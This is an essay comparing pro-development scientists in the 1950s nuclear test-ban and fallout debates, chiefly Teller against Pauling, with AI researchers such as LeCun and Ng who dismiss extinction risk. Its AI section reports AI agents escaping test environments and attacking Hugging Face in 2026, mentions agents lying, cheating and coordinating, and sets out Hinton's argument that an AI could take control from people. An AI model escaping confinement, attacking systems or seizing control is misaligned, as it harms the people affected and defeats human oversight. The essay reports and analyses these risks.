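# Pro-development scientists in the debates over nuclear test bans and AI extinction risk

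## Norms, the scientists who promote them and the scientists who resist them

In the 1950s and early 1960s, American scientists disagreed over whether their government should stop testing nuclear weapons. Some warned that fallout, the radioactive material that drifts through the air and settles on the ground after a nuclear explosion, was harming people worldwide. Others, several of whom designed the weapons, replied that the harm was slight or unproven and that the United States needed to keep testing. Since about 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have split in a similar way. Some of the best known warn of extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans, and want governments to restrain the most advanced work. Other equally prominent researchers reject both the warning and the restraints.

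Scientists on both sides of each dispute had won the same prizes and had often worked in the same laboratories, so a president or a voter could not settle it by asking which side had the real scientists. The disputes therefore raise the question of what happens to a proposed limit on a technology when equally eminent scientists disagree about it.

Political scientists treat such limits as norms, which are shared standards of what states or other actors ought to do, whether or not they are written into law. Nearly all governments now accept the norm that no state should test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence proposed another norm when it called for a prohibition on building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

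### How a norm takes hold

The standard account comes from Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who in 1998 divided the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, norm emergence, norm entrepreneurs (the people or groups that promote a new norm) name a problem, dramatize it, and try to persuade enough important states to adopt their standard. If they succeed, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage begins, a cascade in which the early adopters press the remaining states to follow. Governments that join at this stage often want to conform, look legitimate or be well thought of, and the norm's merits matter less than they did in the first stage. The third stage is internalization, when people stop arguing about the norm and comply out of habit. Many norms never get that far, and plenty fail in the first stage.

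Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states. They drew the figure from past cases and conceded that nobody had a theory of why norms tip when they do. Their main example is women's suffrage, which twenty states had adopted by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848. Those twenty were about a third of the states that then existed, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. It also matters which states adopt a norm, because some are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them.

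With nuclear weapons and AI, the support of the critical states matters far more than the number of states that support a norm. At the start of 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had ever tested a nuclear weapon, and a hundred other governments could not have ended testing by agreeing among themselves. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems. The important persuasion therefore happens largely inside a few governments, among officials who can ask scientists for advice in person, so a small number of scientists on either side can have a great deal of influence.

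### The advantages of defending the existing order

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote much less about the people who resist norms. In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, Bloomfield (2015) objected that scholars had mostly studied successful campaigns and had therefore come to expect resistance to fail. He proposed a new role, the norm antipreneur, for an actor who defends the existing order against a proposed norm. He meant the term neutrally. Any actor can play this role, and because some proposed norms are bad, he allowed that resistance can be "enlightened".

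Bloomfield placed two further roles between the entrepreneur and the antipreneur. Competitor entrepreneurs agree that something must change but want a different norm from the one proposed. Creative resisters prefer the status quo but concede a little to protect the rest of it. Real actors do not always fit these roles. Kotyashko, Ferreira-Pereira and Vieira (2018), in *Normative resistance to responsibility to protect in times of emerging multipolarity*, applied the scheme to the principle that outside states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. They concluded that Russia was an antipreneur, but found Brazil, which proposed extra conditions on the use of force in 2011, harder to classify. Bloomfield had called Brazil a competitor entrepreneur, while Kotyashko and colleagues thought it needed its own category, the "contesting entrepreneur". The disagreement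 reflects a real difficulty, because an actor who proposes an amended norm may want to improve the norm or weaken it, and the amendment can look the same either way.

Bloomfield argues that antipreneurs, who defend the existing order, have an advantage over the entrepreneurs who promote a new norm. Entrepreneurs must first show that the status quo is a serious problem and then that their norm would solve it, while antipreneurs need to win only one of these arguments.

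The simplest way to win the first is to call the warning "alarmist". Bloomfield drew on the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who found that people mostly stick with an existing practice until it fails catastrophically. This is awkward for the campaigns against nuclear testing and AI extinction risk, because deaths from fallout would be scattered among millions of deaths from other causes, and nobody would be left to learn from human extinction.

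An antipreneur who loses the first argument can attack the proposed remedy. People have already invested in the old arrangement, while the new norm is untried and its drawbacks are uncertain. Legro found that even a discredited idea tends to survive unless a credible replacement already exists and has supporters.

Formal rules can add to the defenders' advantage. The International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits for whales, can change them only by a three-quarters vote. Opponents of whaling won a moratorium in 1982 after recruiting enough friendly states to raise the commission's membership from 17 in 1979 to 39. The same rule then worked against Japan and the other whaling states, because they were now the ones seeking change. By the time Bloomfield wrote, the commission had 89 members, split about evenly, and he estimated that Japan would need some 45 new allies to undo the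 moratorium. A determined minority can likewise stop an American treaty, since the Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote.

Clifford Bob does not accept that those who promote norms and those who resist them differ in kind. He studied international fights over gun control and gay rights and found both camps building coalitions, seeking out friendly institutions and smearing each other, and he described them simply as rival entrepreneurs. Bloomfield replied that Bob had picked issues on which no international rule was firmly in place.

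The nuclear case is fairly easy to classify by that distinction. By the mid-1950s testing was an established practice with laboratories, budgets and military plans behind it, so those who defended it were antipreneurs in the full sense. AI is harder to place. No treaty or long custom protects the freedom to build more and more capable systems, which favors Bob's picture of rivals, neither of whom has an established order behind them. Yet companies have spent enormous sums on the work, and it will continue unless somebody stops it. On balance Bloomfield's picture seems closer, though the order being defended is only a few years old.

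Neither scholar was writing about scientists in particular. Unlike a whaling state, a scientist has standing to dispute the facts. A counter-entrepreneur is a scientist who uses that standing to oppose a proposed limit, often by promoting a rival standard. The term doesn't imply that the scientist is wrong or acting in bad faith. The plainer term "pro-development scientist" covers many of the same people. It means a scientist who publicly argues that a contested technology should continue to be developed without the proposed limit.

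### Why agreement among experts matters

An official who hears that fallout causes leukemia, or that an AI system might escape human control, usually has no way to check. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, gave the best-known account of how officials respond. He argued that leaders facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know where their own interests lie, and that they turn to specialists who can explain causes and effects, how the problem connects with others, and which policies might work.

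Haas called such specialists an epistemic community when they form a network of professionals with recognized competence in a field and have four things in common:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a policy project to which they apply their expertise

Agreement about the facts separates epistemic communities from other groups that want something from government. Haas groups people who pursue a common aim on the basis of disputed knowledge with interest groups and social movements, and he classes people who agree on the knowledge but have no common aim as a profession. He also proposed a behavioral test. If new findings undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. This test is hard to apply to forecasts about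 a future technology because it requires findings clear enough to undermine one side's beliefs.

Haas's theory is about the influence of expert communities, and it does not assume that they are right. He wrote that they supply consensus, which is not necessarily truth. The theory would apply just as well to a united profession that was mistaken.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, proposed that a cohesive expert community has more influence than a divided one. She also proposed that experts who agree publicly seem more legitimate, because listeners take their agreement as a sign of careful reasoning. Where several communities offer conflicting evidence, she expected each to find it harder to gain influence. She offered these as hypotheses, and the nuclear and AI disputes are suitable cases for testing them.

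Combined with Bloomfield's argument, they imply that public disagreement among scientists hurts the camp that wants a limit more than the camp that opposes it. While a norm is emerging, its promoters have little to work with except persuasion, and persuading people about a technical danger depends on an agreed account of what the harm is, how large it is and what causes it. Scientists who publicly reject that account remove the basis for persuasion. Cross's higher barrier applies to both camps, since each loses some authority when the other contradicts it. But only the camp that wants change needs that authority, because nuclear tests continue and AI models get bigger if officials give up on deciding who is right.

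Experts evidently do not need to agree completely to influence policy. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) studied the American specialists who developed the idea of nuclear arms control and concluded that their community was a collection of factions with some common ground against shared rivals. This coalition still played a large part in the thinking behind the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. What experts disagree about, and whether the disagreement reaches policymakers, may matter more than whether they agree completely.

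A deeper objection is that leaders choose their experts. Haas acknowledged a school of thought which holds that politicians defer only to advice that serves ends they already have. If so, a split among scientists gives a leader who never wanted a norm a respectable reason to refuse it, but doesn't cause the norm to fail, because the leader would have found another reason if the scientists had been unanimous. Cross reviewed other critics with related complaints. David Toke and Ronald Krebs think scholars have exaggerated how easily experts reach decision-makers, and Krebs suspects that some experts are serving their own careers or their country's strategic interests. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argue that experts get their way by joining political coalitions and bargaining like everyone else.

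The order of events can help distinguish these explanations. If the split among scientists itself weakens support for a limit, some officials should have leaned toward one and drawn back after hearing from scientists who opposed it. If the split only gives officials an excuse, they should have settled on their positions before choosing their advisers.

### Delay, narrowing and defeat

"Damage" can mean several things. The mildest is delay, where governments adopt the norm its promoters asked for, but later than they otherwise would have. According to Haas, for example, leaders may use technical uncertainty to justify waiting and watching, and leave the decision to their successors.

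A norm is narrowed when governments adopt a version that covers less than its promoters wanted, perhaps only the part that experts no longer dispute or the part that burdens the defenders least. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left states free to test underground, so it is a narrowed norm compared with the comprehensive ban that many campaigners had sought. We would also expect narrowing where creative resisters are strong.

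Defeat means that governments adopt no such norm, or adopt the opposite one. It can be hard to distinguish from a long delay. States opened a comprehensive test ban for signature in 1996, more than thirty years after the partial one, and it has never entered into force. Observers would have called the comprehensive ban defeated in 1970 and delayed in 1996, and today either description could be defended.

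Assessing any of the three effects requires a guess about what would have happened had the scientists agreed. The guess is most reliable for narrowing, because there is often a record of what negotiators proposed and then withdrew, and least reliable for delay. None of the three effects is bad in itself. If the warning was mistaken, a delay postpones a needless limit, and a narrower norm may be better than a broad one.

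### The scientists in the two disputes

Most of the leading physicists in the nuclear dispute knew one another from the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, had won the 1939 Nobel Prize in Physics for inventing the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles. Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born theorist, was the hydrogen bomb's most persistent advocate and, with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, found the design that made it work. Teller thought that Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had built the atomic bomb, was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb, and he lobbied for a second laboratory to compete with it. The senior scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, opposed the idea. But Teller found support in the Air Force, Lawrence offered a site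 at Livermore, California, and the new laboratory opened there in September 1952 under Lawrence's young protégé Herbert York. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that promoters of a norm need an organization to work from. Livermore became such an organization for opponents of a test ban, and because its purpose was to develop new weapons, it had a stake in continued testing. Lewis Strauss, a financier who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1953 to 1958, shared the laboratory men's views and had influence with President Eisenhower. He was an antipreneur but not a counter-entrepreneur, because he had no scientific standing of his own, and he relied on Lawrence and Teller for the science.

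Among the scientists who supported a test ban, the chemist Linus Pauling came closest to the textbook norm entrepreneur. He won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, gathered thousands of scientists' signatures on a petition to end testing, and later received the Nobel Peace Prize. Isidor Rabi and Hans Bethe worked mostly from inside the government, as advisers. Rabi, of Columbia University, had won the 1944 Nobel Prize in Physics. Bethe, of Cornell, had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, with Teller on his staff, and had afterwards helped with the hydrogen bomb despite his misgivings. Because of this work, nobody could plausibly tell a president that Bethe did not understand nuclear weapons.

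The AI dispute divides an even smaller circle. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on neural networks, the basis of current AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the technology's dangers, and won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics the next year. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, has turned much of his research toward safety. LeCun, a professor at New York University who spent more than a decade leading AI research at Meta before leaving to start a company, thinks his fellow laureates are wrong about extinction. So does Andrew Ng of Stanford University, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online teaching company Coursera, and who has campaigned against restrictions that he believes would hurt open research. LeCun and Ng have no equivalent of Teller's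 Livermore laboratory. They work through universities, companies and large public followings, and they argue their case publicly, whereas Teller could appeal to secret data that most of his critics were not allowed to see.

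## The dispute over fallout from nuclear tests

Fallout became a public issue after the Castle Bravo test of March 1, 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands to the east and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crewmen got radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. Some contaminated fish had already gone to market in Japan. Police destroyed a thousand tons of other fish that had been mixed with it, and fish prices halved overnight, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*.

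Nobody disputed that heavy fallout close to an explosion was dangerous, but scientists argued about the much thinner fallout that reached everyone else. Hydrogen bombs throw debris into the stratosphere. Caron (2003) explains in *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout* that this debris comes down all over the globe, sometimes for years. Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, announced that the radiation was far below any level that could be "harmful in any way to human beings".

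That statement angered Alfred Sturtevant, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In a speech in June 1954, he said that radiation causes mutations in direct proportion to the dose, that there is almost certainly no dose too small to cause them, and that the great majority are harmful. He drew on work going back to 1927, when Hermann Muller showed that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies. Sturtevant allowed that the gains from testing might be worth the risk and didn't ask for a test ban, but he wanted the government to admit that the risk existed.

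### Strontium-90 and the low-dose question

The most feared ingredient of fallout was strontium-90, which forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split. It loses half its radioactivity in about 28 years. Because strontium is chemically similar to calcium, plants take it up from the soil, cows eat the plants, and people who drink the milk build some of it into their bones. Growing children absorb the most. In the bone, strontium-90 gives off fast electrons that strike the bone and the marrow, where blood cells form, and can cause bone cancer and leukemia.

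The body takes up strontium less readily than calcium. In *Our Nuclear Future*, a book for lay readers, Teller and Latter (1958) calculated that the ratio of strontium to calcium was about 14 times lower in people than in soil. (Albert Latter was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force.) Strontium levels still varied from place to place, and some sheep on calcium-poor Welsh hillsides carried ten times the average. In a 1959 article excerpted in The Saturday Evening Post's *Nuclear Fallout* (2019), Stephen Spencer reported that even if nobody tested again, debris would fall from the stratosphere at an increasing rate for another seven years.

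The radiation doses from fallout were very small. Scientists then measured radiation in roentgens, each equal to roughly 10 of today's millisieverts. Teller and Latter estimated that fallout gave the bones about 0.003 roentgens a year, whereas a sudden dose of 400 or 500 roentgens kills about half the people who receive it. To measure the effects of such a small dose directly, researchers would have had to follow millions of people and detect a handful of extra illnesses. Instead, they had to estimate the effects from those of much larger doses, and there were two main ways to do this.

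One was to assume that harm is proportional to dose all the way down, so that a hundredth of the dose causes a hundredth of the cancers. Then:

extra cases = number of people exposed × average dose × risk per unit of dose

One approach was to assume that any dose of radiation, however small, carried some risk. Since fallout reached the whole population of the world, even a minute dose would then produce thousands of cases. The other was to assume a threshold, a dose below which the body repairs or tolerates the damage. If everyone's dose was below the threshold, there would be no extra cases.

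The strongest evidence for proportionality came from Edward Lewis, another Caltech geneticist, who published it in *Science* in May 1957. Lewis studied four groups who had received large doses of radiation. They were survivors of the atomic bombings, patients treated with X-rays for a spinal disease, children treated with X-rays for enlarged thymus glands, and radiologists. He found that leukemia rose in line with the accumulated dose, and inferred that the disease begins with a mutation in a body cell. Experiments had found no threshold for mutations down to 25 roentgens, so he thought a threshold for leukemia unlikely. The argument was good but required a long extrapolation, because 25 roentgens is more than a hundred times what a person would have received from seventy years of fallout at the level of the time.

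### Pauling's petition and the reply

In *Thresholds of uncertainty*, Jolly (2004) treats two questions as fundamental to the controversy: whether a threshold existed, and how a responsible scientist should behave in a public debate. Pauling answered the second by campaigning. In the spring of 1957 he wrote an appeal for an international agreement to stop testing, and in January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the United Nations the names of more than 9,000 scientists from 43 countries who had signed it. The signatures showed how many scientists shared his concern, but added nothing to the evidence on low doses.

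Teller and Latter replied the next month in *Life*, one of the country's most popular magazines, under the subheading "Fallout Risk is Overrated". They had already made their case more fully and carefully in *Our Nuclear Future*, which they finished before Sputnik's launch in October 1957. The book accepted that harm proportional to dose was "plausible", though "by no means proven". On that assumption, each megaton of fission energy might give about 200 people leukemia or bone cancer, so the roughly 50 megatons released by past tests might cause 10,000 cases. Teller and Latter added that the true number could be several times higher, or zero. About six million people would die of the same diseases over the next thirty years anyway, so statisticians could not detect an additional 10,000 deaths.

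They then compared fallout with radiation that nobody worried about:

| Source of radiation to the bones | Roentgens a year |
|---|---|
| All natural sources, at sea level in the US | 0.15 |
| Cosmic rays at sea level | 0.035 |
| Cosmic rays in Denver | 0.05 |
| Living in a brick house instead of a wooden one | up to 0.03 extra |
| Worldwide fallout | 0.003 |

They wrote that a wristwatch with a luminous dial also gave its wearer much more radiation than fallout did, and that fallout was as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. They based the second comparison on estimates by Hardin Jones of the University of California, who thought that being 10 percent overweight shortened a person's life by a year and a half. For someone who should weigh 150 pounds, that is a little over two days per ounce, and Jones's figures implied that lifetime exposure to fallout would shorten a person's life by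 one or two days.

These comparisons got the doses roughly right, but they don't show that fallout was harmless, because natural radiation may be harmful too. Pauling's 1962 *Comments on the article "The Fallout Scare"* answered a later article in which Teller used the same comparisons. Pauling cited geneticists' estimates that natural radiation caused gross defects in about 200,000 babies a year. If so, adding a few percent to it would hurt thousands more. The comparisons also left out consent, since people choose to smoke or to move to Denver, but a child in Japan or Wales had no say in American and Soviet tests.

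Teller and Latter's evidence from Denver was weaker still. They pointed out that in 1947 leukemia was rarer there, at 6.4 cases per 100,000 people, than in low-lying San Francisco, at 10.3, and suggested that a little radiation might do some good. They conceded that the cities differed in many other ways. Denver also had only about 400,000 people, so its rate was based on about 26 cases, far too few to reveal a small harm or a small benefit.

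The biologist Barry Commoner, an ally of Pauling, told him in a letter that Teller's arguments were "wholly unworthy of a scientist" and that very few people in St. Louis, where Commoner lived, had paid the article much attention. The letter appears in Oregon State University's *Activity Listings* (1958).

### The televised debate

On February 20, 1958, Pauling and Teller met in public for the first time, on *The Great Opposites; Fallout and Disarmament*, a program on the San Francisco television station KQED. Pauling spoke first and read from the *Life* article by Teller and Latter. He quoted their statement that the people of a democracy should be honestly and completely informed, and said the article informed them neither honestly nor completely. He then read passages that he called "not true" or "seriously misleading". He said that if testing continued at the current rate, 15,000 children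 a year would suffer from genetic mutations, and there would be serious effects on people already living.

Teller opened by agreeing with Pauling about the value of peace and human life. He then said that nobody had proved "by any kind of decent and clear statistics" that fallout caused cancer or leukemia. He said that it might or might not do damage, and that very small amounts of radioactivity might even be helpful. He added that the clothes men wore could also cause mutations.

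But Teller and Latter had written that the extra cases would be undetectable among the millions of others even if every one of them was real, so by Teller's own account the statistics he wanted could not exist. The lack of statistics was therefore not evidence for either side. It still helped Teller, because he was defending the existing policy and needed only to keep the harm in doubt, as Bloomfield's account of antipreneurs would predict.

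Most of Teller's case was about war and peace rather than fallout. He argued that giving up tests would not bring peace, because earlier disarmament had helped Hitler and the Soviet leaders were no more trustworthy than he had been. He said that war was worth avoiding except when human freedom was at stake. In his view, the only peace available for the time being was one "based on force", and the United States had to keep testing to maintain that force. A viewer who agreed with him could accept Pauling's estimate of 15,000 children and still want the tests to continue.

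Pauling tried several times to return to genetic damage, then turned to strategy, as Teller had. He said that existing stockpiles were already enough to deter a war and that an agreement to stop testing was the sensible next step. If testing continued and many more countries acquired the weapons, he argued, a catastrophic war would become more likely. This was a reasonable argument, but Pauling's expertise in chemistry gave him no special authority to make it, while Teller was a Hungarian refugee who designed weapons and advised the government on them. Teller spoke last. He talked about the people killed in Hungary, struck the desk twice, and said he was speaking for his own freedom, Pauling's and everyone's.

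In *The Pauling-Teller Debate* (Issues in Science and Technology), Melinda Gormley and Melissae Fellet think Teller held the advantage throughout the broadcast and that Pauling's numbers and mild delivery put him at a disadvantage, though they cite no survey of viewers. At least one newspaper led with Teller's statement that underground hydrogen-bomb tests were safe (Champion, 1958, *Debate with Pauling*).

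Teller had some reason to change the subject, because if stopping the tests really would have exposed the country to conquest, that mattered more than a small rise in leukemia. But his argument depended on another factual claim, that American deterrence would weaken without more tests, and he needed evidence for that as much as Pauling needed evidence about radiation.

### Fifteen thousand children, or one in five thousand

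Pauling had explained his figure the previous October to the California division of the American Cancer Society. Pauling (1957), in *Health Hazards Of Radiation*, started from 75 million births a year worldwide. About 2 percent of babies had serious defects because of bad genes, and he supposed that fallout would raise that number by 1 percent:

75,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 15,000

This works out at one birth in 5,000. Pauling's count of births was too low, since demographers now put the total in the late 1950s at around 100 million. Applying his percentages to that total raises the number of affected children from 15,000 to about 20,000, but the risk to each child is still one in 5,000.

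For an expectant parent, fallout would therefore raise the chance of a serious inherited defect from 2 percent to 2.02 percent, which hardly anyone would notice. For the world as a whole, the same estimate means about 40 more disabled children every day. Both descriptions are accurate. Pauling preferred totals and Teller preferred individual risks, but either man's figures can be converted to the other form. The low end of the range in Teller and Latter's table for a lifetime of fallout was one lost day of life per person, which adds up to about 465,000 years of life for the 170 million Americans of 1958. When Pauling estimated that one 50-megaton bomb would cause 400,000 defective or stillborn babies over 6,000 years, Time's *The Atom* pointed out that this was slightly more than one a week.

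A speaker in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *First Panel Discussion* (1960) put the moral problem well. He said it is wicked to kill a man, but asked, "when does it cease to be wicked to partly kill a man?" If a million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, somebody will probably die, even though the risk to each person seems trivial.

Teller's and Pauling's genetic estimates were closer than they sounded. Teller and Latter estimated that the tests were raising the number of mutations by 0.1 percent, a tenth of Pauling's figure. Most of the difference came from the doses they used. Teller and Latter used the dose that people were then receiving, 0.001 or 0.002 roentgens a year to the reproductive organs. Pauling's 1962 calculation used 0.01 roentgens, the level he expected fallout to reach if testing continued indefinitely at ten megatons of fission a year. Their reasoning was otherwise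 much the same, since both sides assumed that mutations were proportional to dose and attributed about a tenth of the mutations that occur anyway to natural radiation.

Putting Teller and Latter's 0.1 percent into Pauling's formula gives 1,500 children a year, a tenth of Pauling's own estimate of 15,000. Pauling had told the Cancer Society that his number might be wrong but that he would fight "just as hard" over 1,000. An error of that size would therefore not have changed his mind, and there is no sign that it would have changed Teller's.

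Pauling was sometimes careless with his numbers. In November 1958, in remarks reproduced in Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009), he said that each large test sacrificed 15,000 unborn children, and also that each year of testing would probably kill 15,000 people then living. Neither is the same as 15,000 affected births a year. In his 1962 comments he gave a figure of 100,000 defective children a year, but the percentages he had just given yield 20,000. His annual genetic totals would also be reached only after many generations of steady testing, which listeners could easily have missed.

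### Facts and values

By the end, the two sides disagreed about few facts. Teller and Latter wrote that there was "little doubt" that any amount of radiation could cause genetic mutations. On cancer, Pauling conceded in 1962 that there was a very small probability that fallout slightly benefited the people exposed to it, though he thought it almost certainly did slight harm. He also reported that three Atomic Energy Commission scientists had independently reached estimates very close to his own for carbon-14, a long-lived product of the tests. The main open questions were whether there was a threshold dose below which radiation did not cause cancer and how much more testing there would be.

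Much of the rest of the dispute was about wording. Teller called the effect of fallout "insignificant", and Pauling replied that Teller was presenting an opinion about importance as a finding. He complained that Teller's 1962 article never told readers how many children might be affected, which they needed to know to judge for themselves. This was a fair complaint about the article, though less so about *Our Nuclear Future*, where Teller and Latter gave the figure of 10,000 possible cancers.

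Pauling and Teller disagreed more deeply about who bore the burden of proof. Teller thought opponents of testing had to demonstrate harm before the country gave up something useful for its defense. Pauling thought governments had no right to expose everyone on earth to a probable harm, however small. Measurements could not have settled this disagreement. The two men also ranked peace and freedom differently, as Teller said on the air.

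Teller and Latter suspected that fallout was not the real reason people opposed the tests and that most opponents wanted disarmament. They had some grounds for this, since Pauling (1958), in *Let Us Reason Together*, presented a test ban as the first step toward replacing war with international agreements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957) acknowledged the health hazard but stressed that a ban might lead to wider disarmament. Yet neither Pauling's hopes for disarmament nor Teller's hopes for new weapons affect whether strontium-90 causes leukemia. Sturtevant believed that fallout was harmful but did not demand a ban. The philosopher Sidney Hook went further and defended continued testing even though he accepted that it would hurt people, and he counted their injuries among the "tragic costs of freedom".

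Neither Pauling nor Teller passed Haas's test for belonging to an epistemic community, which is that members withdraw when the evidence turns against them. Each had reasons for his policy that would have held even if he had lost the argument about radiation.

Campaigning on fallout also had a drawback for those who wanted to end all testing, because it gave people little reason to oppose tests deep underground. Teller and Latter had already written in 1958 that underground tests would eliminate fallout altogether. In 1963, governments banned all tests except those underground, which addressed the harm that the petitioners had publicized most but allowed weapons development to continue.

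### What later research found

Most regulators now assume that the risk of cancer is proportional to dose, with no threshold. In 2006 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and found it consistent with that assumption, although they judged that for leukemia low doses do less harm per unit than high ones. In 2005 the French Academy of Sciences had argued that the rule exaggerates the danger of low doses. In a 2023 study of some 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, deaths from solid cancers rose with dose even among workers whose total exposure was below 100 milligrays, or roughly 10 roentgens, which strengthened the case for proportionality. Most people received far less than that from fallout, and at a few tenths of a roentgen the rule is still an extrapolation. The rule is also politically contested again. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear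 Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the rule.

Pauling was therefore probably right that fallout would kill some people through cancer. Teller doubted that low doses cause cancer, but the evidence that they do has grown stronger. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, writes that Pauling was right on the merits, but that is too generous to his genetic estimates. Both sides took inherited damage for granted, yet nobody has clearly observed it in people, even in studies of tens of thousands of children of atomic-bomb survivors. Geneticists now think that it takes about 100 roentgens to double the human mutation rate, twice what Teller and Latter assumed, and they expect far fewer inherited disorders than Pauling did.

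Teller's comparisons of dose were sound. The United Nations committee that tracks radiation estimates that average exposure from the tests peaked in 1963 at about 5 percent of the natural level. He was also right that nobody could detect the resulting cancers in worldwide statistics. The major reviews have not supported his suggestion that a little radiation might be good for people. He and Latter were also much too quick to report that the Marshall Islanders exposed in 1954 were apparently all in good health. Most of the young children from Rongelap, the worst-hit inhabited atoll, later developed thyroid abnormalities, and one who was a year old at the time of the test died of leukemia in 1972.

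Averages also hid the danger of radioactive iodine, which got much less attention than strontium-90. The iodine decays within weeks, but it reaches fresh milk in days and collects in the thyroid gland, which is small in children and so receives a concentrated dose. A writer in The New York Review of Books cites an estimate that the 1957 Nevada tests alone caused some 38,000 thyroid cancers and about 2,000 deaths.

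## The dispute over human extinction from AI

In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun and Ng did not sign it. The two sides disagreed mostly about hypothetical machines until July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) got out of closed test environments at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Then Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Coxon as writing that employees of the leading companies "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Both sides restated their cases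 over the following weeks.

The scientists who give this warning generally imagine a machine that threatens people without hating them. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts Hinton's example of an AI with a harmless goal, such as reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people, while a smarter one would realize that its users wanted a better world to live in. Hinton thinks that even the smarter system might take control away from them, because control makes almost any task easier. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. When Kennedy asked Hinton in November whether AI might exterminate mankind, he answered that there was "a significant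 chance" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

Skeptics have at least five arguments against this forecast. They don't depend on one another, and few skeptics make all of them.

### What language models lack

LeCun's best-known argument is that today's AI is the wrong kind of machine. In a 2024 conversation excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he explained that developers train a language model by hiding some of the words in a text and adjusting the model until it can fill the gaps. He doubts that a machine can learn how the physical world works this way, however much text it gets. In the same conversation he said that a large model had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much. His figure for the child assumes some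 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry 20 million bytes a second.

He also has a mathematical argument, which he was presenting in lectures by 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose that each token has a small probability *e* of sending the answer off course, and that the model cannot recover. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then:

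P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, the chance of making no errors is 37 percent after 1,000 tokens and less than 1 percent after 5,000. If LeCun is right, long chains of reasoning or action should nearly always fail.

Neither argument is conclusive. Much of what the eye takes in is repetitive, and people born blind are no less intelligent than sighted people. The formula assumes that mistakes are permanent, but current models often correct their mistakes. The attack on Hugging Face also required many steps in the right order, so the agents must have been able to recover from at least some errors.

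Training has changed too. In September 2026, Bengio explained in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that imitating human writing is now only the first stage. In the second, developers use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which they adjust the model to make behavior they judge good more likely. Models practice reasoning on problems with checkable answers and using software to complete tasks. An argument about what a machine can learn by filling in missing words doesn't cover what it can learn in the second stage.

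In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, LeCun called present AI systems "still not very good at reasoning" and said they would not reach human level for quite a while. But in Seoul in October, the Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quoted him as saying that AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is important because AI systems are software, so a machine that does original work in those two fields might help to build its own successor even if it could not do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. The exception may also need to be wider, since Anthropic announced in September that its Claude model had helped to discover an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR, as Ma notes.

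The argument remains persuasive about robots, which need the physical understanding that LeCun says is missing. But it can show at most that the risk of extinction is not immediate, because LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually and his own company is trying to build AI that understands the physical world. If the company succeeds, he will need a different reason not to worry about extinction.

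### Whether an intelligent machine would seek control

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a different argument, that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have that drive because they evolved in social groups, where high rank helped them survive and reproduce. Orangutans are clever but mostly solitary, and LeCun often points out that they show little drive to dominate. Machines did not evolve in groups, so they would have the drive only if somebody built it in.

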